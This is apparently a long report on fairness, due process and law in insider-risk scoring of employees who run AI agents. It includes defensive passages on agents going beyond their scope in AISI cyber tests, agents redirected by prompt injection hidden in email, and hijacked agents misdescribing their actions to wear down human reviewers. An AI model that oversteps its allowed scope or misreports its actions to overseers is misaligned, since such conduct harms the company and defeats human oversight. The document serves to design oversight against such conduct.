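Some philosophers deny that the contractors' higher false positive rate is unfair in itself. Long imagines a teacher who marks two classes by the same standard and whose Bs are correct 80% of the time in both. In the stronger class, 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A get a B (10%), compared with 4 of 10 in the weaker class (40%). The same paper would get the same mark in either class, so a student wrongly given a B in the weaker class could not blame his class for the mark. Likewise, if the company's score ignores employment status, a contractor would get the same score as a permanent employee with the same record.

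Hedden makes the point with coins in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each person gets a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. A forecaster predicts heads whenever the labeled chance is above one half, which is as fair and accurate as any prediction could be. In room A, 12 coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 have a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 have a 60% chance and 10 have a 40% chance. Ten coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. Yet the forecaster wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 tails in room A and 4 of the 10 in room B. This forecaster can fail every one of the eleven statistical tests of fairness that Hedden examines except calibration.

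The coin example shows that a fair score can have unequal error rates, but a company's score could still be unfair. The rooms in the example don't affect how the coins land, whereas a company decides what access contractors get, how much training they receive and how often anyone checks their agents. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute goes further and argues that his example doesn't apply to most automated decision systems, and that some of the tests he rejects may be necessary for widely used systems.

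*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) compares false positive and false negative rates within each group. COMPAS's false positive rate was 1.6 times its false negative rate for Black defendants, but only about half its false negative rate for white defendants. Its errors therefore tended to be too harsh on Black defendants and too lenient on white defendants. Hellman says that such an imbalance is an important reason to suspect unfairness, though it isn't unfair in itself.

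Calibration has critics too. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that a calibrated score can't "mean the same thing" for every group in the way that matters, though people often say it does, because each person belongs to many groups. For example, half of the 300 flagged contractors might work days and have a 32% chance of a violation, while the other half work nights and have an 8% chance. Flagged contractors would still have a 20% chance overall, but the flag would greatly exaggerate the risk from those who work nights. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi, 2022) concludes that a lack of calibration is unfair only in some settings. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* uses ordinary hiring to argue that fairness doesn't require calibration at all.

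For an employer, Long's most useful suggestion is to set thresholds by how much harm mistakes do. If a false flag does *c* units of harm and catching a violation does *m* units of good, it makes sense to flag someone whose chance of a violation is above *c*/(*c* + *m*). When *m* is nine times *c*, the threshold is 10%. If a false flag does twice as much harm to a contractor as to a permanent employee, the contractor's threshold should be 2/11, or about 18%. This justifies a higher threshold for contractors when a flag blocks their agents and costs them income. If a flag only leads to a log review, the harm is about the same for everyone, so a higher threshold isn't justified.

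### How close to fair can a score get?

The theorems rule out perfect equality, but an employer might accept small differences. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small gaps between groups and found many models that roughly satisfied several conflicting criteria at once. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Both results can be true because people choose how large a gap still counts as small.

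*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that the size of the gaps depends on the score's error and on how differently the two groups behave. If a score is calibrated for the whole population, the weighted sum of its miscalibration within groups and its differences in average score between groups equals its mean squared error multiplied by a measure of the difference in behavior. In the company, contractors are 50% of the people with violations and 33% of those without, so that measure is 17 percentage points. Halving the score's mean squared error would halve the total. Elzayn and Goldin also found that many techniques for making scores fairer mostly exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and that those that reduce accuracy tend to increase the total.

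Better prediction can narrow the gap in false flags between groups while leaving one group more likely to be falsely flagged. If the company raised the PPV from 20% to 50% in both groups and still caught 60% of violators, it would flag 1.2% of harmless permanent employees and 2.5% of harmless contractors. The gap would shrink from about five percentage points to about one, but harmless contractors would still be twice as likely to be flagged. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) measures unfairness by this ratio, although most research uses the difference. The difference is more informative for an employer deciding how much harm its score does, because it shows how many more false flags there are per hundred harmless contractors than per hundred harmless permanent employees. The ratio is more useful for noticing that something about the groups needs explaining.

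A company also cannot prove its score fair by working through a list of tests. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ at all, a score that passes every test on a finite list will fail some test that isn't on it. The paper also shows that a designer can get close to fairness while keeping some predictive power, but the further apart the groups' base rates are, the more fairness the designer must give up for the same predictive power.

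### When the records are unequal

All these calculations treat the recorded rates of 2% and 4% as the truth. Suppose instead that 8% of people in both groups really break the rules, and that reviewers notice a quarter of the permanent staff's violations and half of the contractors'. The records will still show 2% and 4%. If flagged violators are no more likely than others to have their violations noticed, the company's results really look like this:

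| | Permanent staff | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| People who really break the rules | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 240 | 120 |
| People who don't | 4,600 | 2,300 |
| Of these, flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Share of flagged people who really break the rules | 80% | 40% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 1.3% | 7.8% |

A flag is half as reliable for contractors as for permanent employees, although the company's records show it as equally reliable for both. A harmless contractor is also six times as likely as a harmless permanent employee to be flagged. Hedden and Long would object to this score too, because the same flag now stands for very different risks in the two groups.

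Chouldechova warns of the same problem with COMPAS, because arrest records leave out people whom police never catch. In the FBI figures she cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, fairness tests that use arrests can mislead. Before an employer debates which fairness test to use, it should check its own records by reviewing random samples of sessions from contractors and permanent employees, with equal thoroughness for both groups. Random tax audits exposed disparities in a similar way that targeted audits could not.

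### Espionage charges by ethnicity

Prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, a 1996 US law against stealing trade secrets, provide evidence from real insider cases. Many of the accused are employees who allegedly copied files for a new employer or a foreign company. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) examined 276 defendants charged between 1996 and 2020 and inferred their ethnicity from their names. Among those whose cases had ended, 26% of defendants with Asian names and 11% of those with Western names were possibly innocent, meaning that prosecutors dropped all charges, a jury acquitted them, or they were convicted only of a minor offence such as a false statement to investigators. In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (Kim, 2018), an earlier study of 187 defendants, the corresponding shares were 22% and 11%.

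ProPublica had asked what share of harmless people COMPAS flagged. Kim asked what share of accused people may have been harmless, which is closer to Northpointe's test. COMPAS roughly passed that test, but the espionage prosecutions did not, because an accusation appears to have been less reliable when the defendant had an Asian name.

Kim acknowledges innocent explanations, such as prosecutors charging some suspects early, on weaker evidence, because they fear that a suspect with ties to China may flee there. But of 249 defendants whom courts released on bail, only one fled. In *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, Mulvenon criticises Kim's methods and argues that nationality explains China-related theft better than ethnicity does. Yet Kim found that charges failed even more often against Asian Americans, at about one in three. This figure is less certain, because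 Kim counted defendants as US citizens unless court documents or press releases identified them as foreign. Kim's method classed about half of the defendants with Chinese names as citizens. Fang and Li read more of the court files for *Red Scare?* (2021) and put the share at 36%.

Fang and Li collected data on 419 defendants, including some companies, and found that courts dismissed the case or juries acquitted in 30.3% of completed cases against defendants with Chinese names, compared with 18.1% for others. A gap like this can arise without prejudice. If the other group included more people caught in the act, a smaller share of its cases would fail even if prosecutors required the same minimum of evidence against everyone. Fang and Li therefore compared cases that were arguably close calls, and found the same pattern. They conclude that prejudice may have affected the decisions to prosecute.

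Their figures leave out 33 fugitives, 24 of whom had Chinese names. If every fugitive had been tried and convicted, the rates would have been about 24% and 17%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But fugitives aren't always guilty. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee, stayed in China for years after her indictment, and a jury acquitted her on all counts when she stood trial.

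The case of Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, shows how an ordinary record can look suspicious. Prosecutors accused him of emailing secret plans for a device called a pocket heater to researchers in China. The plans he sent were for a different device, whose design was already public. Armed agents arrested him at home and the university removed him as department chair before prosecutors dropped the charges. The charges were for wire fraud, so they don't appear in these studies. An analyst reading an agent's log could make the same mistake if she sees technical files going to China and doesn't know what they contain.

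Birthplace would be a very poor warning sign. Nowrasteh estimates that the chance of someone born in China committing espionage was about 1 in 404,000 a year. The estimate counts only identified spies, and people with access to valuable secrets are presumably more likely to spy. But even at 100 times that rate, a company with 1,000 employees born in China would expect one case in about four years, and if it treated birthplace as a warning sign, it would wrongly suspect the other 999.

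An employer can run a simple version of these tests on its own monitoring. For each group, it can calculate what share of the agent actions it held for review turned out to be harmless. If that share is much higher for employees with foreign names, reviewers may be holding their agents' actions on weaker evidence, and the borderline decisions are worth rechecking.

### Signals that stand in for protected traits

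A score can disadvantage an ethnic group even if nobody enters ethnicity into it. COMPAS, for example, doesn't use race. Kim warns that investigators sometimes choose suspects partly by characteristics that minorities share, such as having friends and colleagues in another country. Several common signals in insider risk software could have a similar effect.

Foreign travel is the clearest example. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom have close family abroad. In a year, 60 of these 100 sign in from another country while visiting relatives, and 45 of the other 900 do so while on holiday. An alert for foreign sign-ins would flag 105 people, and 57% of them would be from the tenth of the staff with close family abroad. The company could instead compare each sign-in with the trips that employees have registered. That would clear most of the 105 and still catch a thief who used an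 employee's account from a country the employee wasn't visiting.

Working hours can be a proxy for sex, religion or family circumstances. Many scores treat activity late at night or at weekends as suspicious. A mother who finishes her work after her children are asleep, or an observant Jewish employee who stops on Friday afternoon and catches up on Sunday, would get a higher risk score than a colleague who did the same work from nine to five. Comparing each person's hours with their usual pattern helps, but it can penalise someone whose shifts change often, and employers may assign such irregular shifts mostly to recent immigrants.

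Disability can affect both a person's behaviour and their agent's. An employee who can't type for long may have an agent do nearly everything, so that agent will log many more file accesses than a colleague's agent. A screen reader or dictation software can produce unusual patterns of activity, and medical treatment can lead to odd hours, long absences and a poor performance review. A score that included all of these would count one condition as several separate warning signs.

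Job type is harder to judge because it is often really connected with risk. Database administrators can lose more data than receptionists, whatever their sex or ethnicity. But if most of a company's contractors come from one ethnic group, a penalty for contractors falls mainly on that group. Long notes that any feature that correlates with race, such as income, is in a weak sense a stand-in for it. A score without any such features might be useless. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ between groups, a score that contains no trace of group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, has no predictive power.

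The company can instead test each signal by removing it from the score, then checking in randomly reviewed sessions how many violators the score still finds and whom it now flags by mistake. If foreign sign-ins predict stolen accounts only when the employee has no registered trip, the company should count only those sign-ins. If night work predicts nothing once the score accounts for a person's job, the company should drop that signal. The test requires data on ethnicity, disability or religion that many employers don't hold, and employees may reasonably hesitate to give it to the department that monitors them. An outside auditor could hold the data and report only the error rates for each group.

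## What is owed to the person who is scored?

Even a score that treated every group equally would be wrong about many individuals, and each of them needs a way to find out and get the mistake corrected. The more a score can harm an employee, the more her employer owes her. If the score only affects whose agent logs an analyst reads first, the company should tell employees that it scores them and what kinds of data it uses. If the company blocks an employee's agent, it should also give her a reason and a quick review by a second person. Before it disciplines her, it should prove what she did without relying on the score. EU law already requires some of this, while US law requires much less of private employers.

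### What due process requires

Due process is the principle that a government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. The government must usually tell the person what it plans to do and why, and let her contest the reasons before an impartial decision-maker. The US Constitution guarantees due process only against governments, so a public university that dismissed a professor because of her risk score might have to provide it, but a private company would not. Even a public employee is entitled to it only if she could lose a protected interest, such as a job whose contract limits the grounds for dismissal, and she probably loses nothing of that kind when an analyst reads her agent's log. But a mistaken flag does the same damage in a private company, so due process is still a good test of how that company treats its staff.

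US courts decide how much procedure someone is due by weighing what the person could lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what the safeguard would cost, a test the Supreme Court set out in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976).

*Technological Due Process*, by the legal scholar Danielle Citron (2008), argues that automated systems erode each of these protections. Some US benefits systems stopped people's payments without telling them first. Others kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so nobody could give the person adequate reasons. People who got a hearing could rarely show where the software had gone wrong. The hearing officer might also assume that computers don't make mistakes. Courts treat a financial interest in the case as a reason to replace an officer, but not this automation bias.

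Risk scores for employees can fail in the same ways. If a high score makes an analyst suspicious of an ordinary export, the employee can't correct an impression she doesn't know about.

Citron also thinks that the Mathews test underrates the value of examining software. Suppose an expert would charge $30,000 to examine a company's risk score, and a mistaken block costs an employee $1,000 in lost work. The examination would cost far more than it could save in one appeal, but if it uncovers a fault that would otherwise block 100 people by mistake every year, it prevents $100,000 of losses in the first year. Courts usually assume that a new safeguard will cost the same in every later case, as a hearing does. But once a programmer has corrected the software, every later case benefits at almost no cost.

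Appeals also matter because organisations tend to notice only the errors that let a threat through. If a terrorist gets onto a plane, Citron writes, officials may well study and fix the no-fly list software, but they probably won't if it stops a four-year-old. Likewise, an employer is sure to ask why its score missed a thief, but it may never learn that the score slowed down a harmless employee unless she has somewhere to complain.

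This does not require giving up automation. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later article that Citron co-wrote, argues that agencies should adopt automated tools only where doing so makes the agency more legitimate. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale 2014) proposes that regulators test scoring systems and that people get a meaningful chance to challenge adverse decisions based on mistaken scores.

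### Two secret scores in court

In State v. Loomis (2016), Eric Loomis appealed his sentence because the judge had considered his risk scores from COMPAS, software whose formula its maker kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider such scores. Loomis couldn't see how the software weighed each fact, but he had the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including his 12 earlier arrests. He could check these answers and argue that other facts made the score misleading.

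The court required every report with a COMPAS score to carry warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that nobody has yet validated the software on Wisconsin's population. Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court failed to protect due process rights. A weakness of the warnings is that they caution a judge about the score without indicating how much to discount it. The case was also easy in one sense, since the sentencing judge said that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

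The court's limits on the use of scores are more helpful to an employer because they allow something close to score-based monitoring. A score may inform how closely officers supervise someone on probation, including through drug tests and electronic monitoring. But a judge may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own.

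Houston's teachers had more success a year later. Their school district rated them by how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average, using a formula owned by the software company SAS. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In each of the three school years to 2014, between 20% and 25% of those teachers left.

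In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas explained that a teacher facing dismissal must learn the cause in enough detail to show any error. Houston's teachers couldn't do this, and even their expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, couldn't reproduce the scores. Each score depended on other teachers' results, so one mistake could affect everyone's. The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate a single score without paying to rerun the whole analysis. A teacher who scored −2.01 fell into the lowest category and one who scored −1.99 did not, although the difference was meaningless.

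The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. They could question the laboratory's director, but they couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. The appeals court found this unfair.

The judge wrote that the proper remedy was to stop basing such important decisions on a secret formula, not to make SAS reveal its trade secrets. The ruling wasn't a final judgment, but it let the teachers' procedural claim go forward and rejected their other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of rating anyone. The district settled that October, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The AFT, a national teachers' union, said the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 in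 legal costs.

The two rulings are compatible. Loomis could check the facts behind his score, and the score didn't decide his sentence. The teachers couldn't check the calculation or most of the data, and a low score was itself grounds for ending a contract.

How well an employee can check her risk score depends on how her company calculates it. If her score rose because of three file transfers, she can check each of them. If it rose because her agent was more active than her colleagues' agents, she would also need their data, just as the teachers needed other teachers' results. If the company has deleted her agent's log, she is in the same position as the air traffic controllers.

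### When a flag becomes a verdict

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan unemployment agency's MiDAS system accused about 40,000 people of fraud. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later admitted that the system had imposed large fines automatically and that no human had double-checked its conclusions. The state took money from people's pay and tax refunds. A news report in the AI Incident Database puts the error rate as high as 93%.

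The agency eventually acknowledged the errors and issued refunds, according to CBS News' *Judge OKs $20M deal in mess over jobless aid determinations*, but many people had lost money in the meantime. Some of them sued in 2015. More than eight years later, in January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, as Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

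The flags from a good employee risk score could be wrong even more often than those from MiDAS. In the company of 10,000 where 10 people will use an agent to do harm, about 98% of the people the score flags are harmless. The errors in Michigan did so much damage because the state treated each flag as proof of fraud. An employer does something similar, to a lesser degree, if its software automatically blocks a flagged person's agent.

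### An insider-threat unit without a check on it

People can be denied a fair procedure without any scoring software. The US Commerce Department's Investigations and Threat Management Service (ITMS) looked for insider threats, among other duties. In a 2021 report, minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that it had targeted parts of the department with comparatively many Asian American employees. Whistleblowers said agents had run ethnic surnames through secure databases without evidence of a threat. ITMS also searched employees' email for Chinese phrases such as "funding support" and "state key laboratory", which any scientist with colleagues in China might use.

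The department's own lawyers found no evidence that ITMS had opened or prolonged investigations because of race or national origin, Stars and Stripes (2021) reported. But they found serious procedural failures. The US Department of Commerce's *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021) counted about 1,945 open cases, of which perhaps a third or more had been inactive since 2017 or earlier. Most were minor, and only 54 were full investigations. The reviewers found only two investigations in the unit's history that had led to criminal charges.

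A 1995 presidential order entitled employees whose security clearances came under review to a detailed written explanation, the relevant documents, a lawyer and an appeal. According to the Senate report, ITMS and the agencies that acted on its claims provided few, if any, of these. One employee lost access to secure rooms and never learned why, but will have to explain the matter at future clearance reviews. A government lawyer whom nobody accused of wrongdoing had still not moved up a pay grade nearly a decade after an investigation. Axios' *Commerce unit went "rogue" with race-based investigations, Senate report says* (2021) describes a lawsuit by an employee named Chen, who said agents questioned her for seven hours, refused her a lawyer and ignored evidence in her favour. Prosecutors dropped the criminal charges against her.

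An open case can harm someone even if it never leads to a decision they can appeal. One employee's case reportedly stayed open for four years with no sign that anyone was working to resolve it. A company needs deadlines for closing such cases, and someone outside the security team to enforce them.

The department accepted the recommendation to eliminate ITMS. The reviewers also wanted the department not to use the unit's information in later decisions without legal review and independent corroboration, and to tell employees about their rights to see and correct their records. A company that abandons a faulty risk score should take similar care, because an old "high-risk" label can stay in a personnel file long after the company stops using the software.

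### What EU law requires

Private employers in the EU have duties to the people they score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, but she can then give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

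Article 22 can apply even when a person has the final say. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that the decision was the bank's, but the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a company whose analysts approve nearly every block that the software suggests is probably making automated decisions.

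A second ruling, from February 2025, concerned the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of the firm's automated assessment. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the firm had actually used their data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result could help. If the firm claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much to disclose. An employee might learn from such an explanation that three transfers of renamed files raised her risk level to elevated, and that two would not have.

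Ranking logs for review probably falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because it rarely has a significant effect on anyone. A seven-day block is harder to classify, because Article 22 might cover a contractor who loses a week's income but not a salaried manager. Whether or not Article 22 applies, the GDPR requires the employer to tell people what data it collects about them and why.

The EU's AI Act also regulates the scoring software. It classes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. Many insider risk scores would probably qualify, since the exemption for minor tasks doesn't extend to systems that profile people. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also classes agents that screen job applicants as high-risk, but the only AI Act rules it lists for coding agents concern transparency. A company could therefore have stricter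 duties for the software that scores an engineer than for the coding agent she runs.

Very simple scores may fall outside the Act, because it covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A rule that raises someone's risk level after two recorded incidents does not infer anything, although the software that identified the incidents might.

Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duty until 2 December 2027. For now, employees must rely mainly on the GDPR and national employment law.

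Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI that assesses, solely from profiling or personality traits, how likely a person is to commit a crime. The text doesn't limit the ban to the police, but the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind courts, extend it to private companies mainly when they act for the police or have a legal duty to assess the risk of particular crimes. On that reading, a company that scores its staff to protect its own data is probably outside the ban. The ban also doesn't cover AI that helps people assess someone's part in a crime from verifiable facts, such as a record of copied files. A score that predicted theft only from poor performance reviews and a resignation date would come closest to what the Act prohibits.

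### What US law requires of private employers

No general federal law in the United States requires private employers to tell employees about their risk scores. California comes closest to requiring this. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions about workers, such as assigning work, suspension or dismissal, must tell workers about it. Workers can ask how the technology contributed to a decision about them. In some cases they can also opt out, unless the employer lets them appeal to a human.

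These rules apply only if the technology replaces or nearly replaces human judgement. They don't apply if an analyst understands the score, considers other evidence and has the authority to reach a different conclusion. Ranking logs isn't a significant decision under the rules, and a short block on an agent may not be one either.

Another part of the same regulations fits insider risk software better. Since 1 January 2026, businesses have had to assess the privacy risks of software that uses systematic observation to infer things like a worker's reliability or behaviour. Businesses that already used such software have until the end of 2027. The assessment may lead an employer to drop a bad signal, but the regulations give workers no right to read the assessment.

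The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act may apply if an outside firm supplies the score. The act also covers reports about a person's character or reputation that firms compile for employers. An employer needs the employee's written permission to obtain such a report. Before acting against her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can dispute errors with the firm that compiled it.

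Software that only analyses an employer's own logs for that employer probably doesn't produce a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but a vendor that adds records from other employers or public sources is more likely to. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which helps enforce the Act, took a broad view of which worker scores it covers in October 2024. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the Act itself didn't change. The protections are also weaker when an employer hires a firm to investigate suspected misconduct. The employer then doesn't need the employee's permission and owes her only a summary after it has acted against her. An American employee may therefore have more rights over a score that her employer buys than over one that it calculates itself.

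### Does notice help the guilty?

Security teams' objection that explaining a score teaches thieves how to avoid it is a weak argument against telling staff that scoring exists. A thief in a large company probably expects some monitoring anyway, and the announcement may deter others.

Naming the inputs reveals more, since someone who knows that large downloads count toward the score can copy a few files a day instead. But Microsoft publishes its default conditions, including the seven-day window, so a careful thief can already look them up. Secrecy would mainly keep the information from honest employees, who could use it to register a trip abroad or warn the security team before a large transfer. A company can tell staff what kinds of data it uses and still keep its own thresholds private.

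Secrecy is easier to justify during a live investigation, because a warning could lead a thief to delete evidence or take everything that night. In the company of 10,000, the score flags about 508 people, eight of whom are harmful. If the company told everyone about their flags immediately, it would warn all eight. If analysts first read the logs and opened investigations into 25 people, including seven of the eight, the company could tell the other 483 and warn only one harmful person. It could tell the 25 when it acted against them or closed their cases, by a deadline that only someone outside the security team could extend.

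An employee will notice when the company blocks their agent, so the company gains little by refusing to say why. It may have good reason to hide how it detected the activity, but it can still name the action it blocked. The security objection is therefore weak in many of the cases where an employee most needs a reason.

If some details must stay secret, an independent person can check them on employees' behalf. Citron discusses a proposal for a board with security clearance to review the no-fly list, including how many people it wrongly matched. A company could ask an outside auditor or staff representatives to check the secret details in confidence. These reviewers could find faults in the score, but they couldn't replace an employee's own explanation, since she may be the only one who knows that a client asked for the files.

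### More protection as the stakes rise

The table applies the Mathews test to three uses of a score.

| What the company does | What it tells the employee | How she can respond | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads her agent's log sooner | That it scores staff, and from what kinds of data | See and correct the data about her | An analyst |
| Holds or blocks her agent | Which action it stopped and why, at once | Ask for a review within a working day | Someone other than the analyst who approved the block |
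| Disciplines her | The charge and all the evidence, in writing | A hearing, with time to prepare and someone to help her | A manager outside the security team |

Holding a hearing for every employee whose log an analyst reads would be a far greater burden than the harm it prevented. But the review has to stay within the security team. If a manager considering an employee for promotion learns that she is "high-risk", the score has begun to affect her career, and she is owed a chance to answer. Correcting the data also matters, because what a thief does with her account shouldn't stay on her record as her own conduct.

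When someone's agent is about to send out a whole database, the company may have to block it first and hear the person's side afterwards. The review must then be quick, because an appeal that takes two weeks is useless against a seven-day block. If the company blocked an agent once a year for each of the 508 flagged people, and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 127 hours a year, or about two and a half hours a week. Reviewers should look at what the agent did before they see the score, to reduce automation bias.

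The company should also track how often reviewers lift a block. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a computed risk level in about 10% of cases. But nearly all of the flagged employees are harmless, so reviewers who lifted only 10% of blocks for suspected theft would probably be deferring to the score.

When the company considers discipline, it should leave the score out. The score may be useful evidence, but even when a flagged person's agent exported the whole database in the earlier example, the chance of harm was only 14%, which is far too low to justify punishing anyone. If the log and other evidence prove that the person stole the data, the company doesn't need the score. Using the score to make up for missing proof would mean punishing someone for resembling people who steal.

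An employee whose agent caused the trouble may also not know what she is accused of doing, a problem Loomis and the teachers did not have. She needs the agent's full log, including its instructions and the documents it read, to show that hidden text in an email redirected it or that it went beyond her request. If the agent ran under her login, the log may not separate its actions from hers. If the company chose that arrangement, it should give her the benefit of the doubt and discipline her only when other evidence shows what she did or told the agent to do.

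## What else could decide how closely an agent is monitored?

A company can monitor agents closely without scoring the people who deploy them. It can hold risky actions for approval regardless of who requested them, restrict agents that have wide access or a poor record, use software to read every log, or act on specific evidence about a person, such as a confirmed stolen password. Each of these measures misses some harm that a good risk score would catch. Combining them would probably prevent more harm than a score alone, mainly because they also apply to agents that cause harm while working for employees with clean records. The main drawback is that more harmless employees have to wait for approvals.

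### What the agent is about to do

The researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 recommended that people step in at defined points in an agent's work, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Singapore's own framework for AI agents lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

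Monitoring could also depend on whether an agent's actions are reversible. If a company can undo an agent's mistakes, it can hold back fewer of the agent's actions. An agent that moves 400 old files to a recycle bin can usually go ahead, but nobody can recall a file once a stranger has downloaded it. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions so that a company can reverse a whole group at once.

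In the company of 10,000, ten people use an agent to do harm each year. Five of them have the agent export the whole customer database, and so do 500 harmless employees. Suppose another 20 exports result from prompt injection or an agent's mistakes, which could happen to anyone. The company can hold exports only for the 508 people with high risk scores, or hold every export of the whole database. Either way, a second person reviews each held export and recognises the bad ones.

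| | Hold high scorers' exports | Hold every export |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious employees' exports stopped | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Misdirected or mistaken agents' exports stopped | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Harmless exports delayed | 25 | 500 |
| Review time at 15 minutes each | 7.5 hours a year | 131 hours a year |

The figure of 20 agent errors is invented, but holding every export would stop more bad exports whatever the true figure. It would also delay 20 times as many harmless ones. The company could reduce these delays by approving in advance routine reports that always go to the same place in its own systems. If 400 of the 500 harmless exports were such reports, reviewers would see 125 exports a year, and one in five would be bad.

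That proportion matters because reviewers who see almost only harmless requests start to approve them by reflex. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers down, or by having a hijacked agent make its action look harmless in a summary. Reviewers should therefore see the files and their destination in the company's own log rather than rely on the agent's description.

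Many developers have adopted approval by action, but that doesn't prove it prevents harm. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose in *AI and Human Oversight* that people take an active part in the decisions of riskier AI systems and only monitor low-risk ones. They illustrate the idea with examples from lending, education and healthcare but don't test it. They also cite Green's objection that people often can't do the oversight that policies require.

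Holding large exports also misses harm that an agent does in small steps. An agent that copies 200 customer records a day never triggers the hold, but after 50 days it has copied 10,000. A limit on the running total would catch this if the company combined the totals for all of an employee's agents. A rule about actions can't distinguish a thief's export from an identical one by an honest colleague, so the reviewer has to.

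### What the agent can reach and how it has behaved

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that an agent can do more harm when it has more access or its task has higher stakes. That is why, in the earlier example, reading all of the administrators' sessions caught so many more incidents, even though the administrators had clean records.

According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents went beyond their scope in its cyber tests. The pause lasted until it had tightened internet access, begun to monitor runs in real time, and reconsidered how it designs the tests. None of these changes depends on which employee starts a run.

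A company can rate an agent by its access. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a way for financial institutions to do this. It rates an agent's possible impact from 1, for an agent that only looks things up, to 10, for one that can trade or decide on credit without human confirmation. It rates autonomy from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. It also adds up the agent's tools, weighting each by how much damage it could do. This total has a cap, so a long list of harmless tools alone can't move an agent into a higher tier.

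Agents in the top tier have to pass more tests before they run, including attempts at prompt injection. If an agent fails, the scheme also blocks every agent that depends on it. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked the six agents that depended on the faulty one and left the other ten running. Narayanan and Nagaraj haven't tested the scheme in a real bank.

An agent can also earn more freedom by working reliably and lose it after an incident. Amazon Web Services recommends that agents lose autonomy automatically when software detects a security problem. Microsoft already gives agents their own risk profiles in Purview.

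An agent's record can build up much faster than a person's, because many employees use the same agent. To be 95% confident that serious incidents occur in fewer than one session in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 sessions without one. An agent that ran 100 sessions a day would take 300 days to reach that number. If 10,000 employees each ran 500 sessions a year with the same model and set-up, they would reach it together in just over two days. Someone would still have to check that the sessions were harmless.

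An agent's record can also go out of date without the company doing anything. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a provider can update the underlying model, so an agent that passed every test yesterday may run on a different model today. Their scheme checks for new versions automatically. A good record is also weak evidence about a new kind of task. For example, reading invoices for a year without trouble doesn't show that an agent can safely pay them.

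In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should treat the model itself as a possible insider risk. He doesn't assume that models are malicious, but says that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be taken over by an attacker. He therefore argues that the controls on a model's access and actions should sit outside the model, that every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record, that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, and that no model should be responsible for checking its own work.

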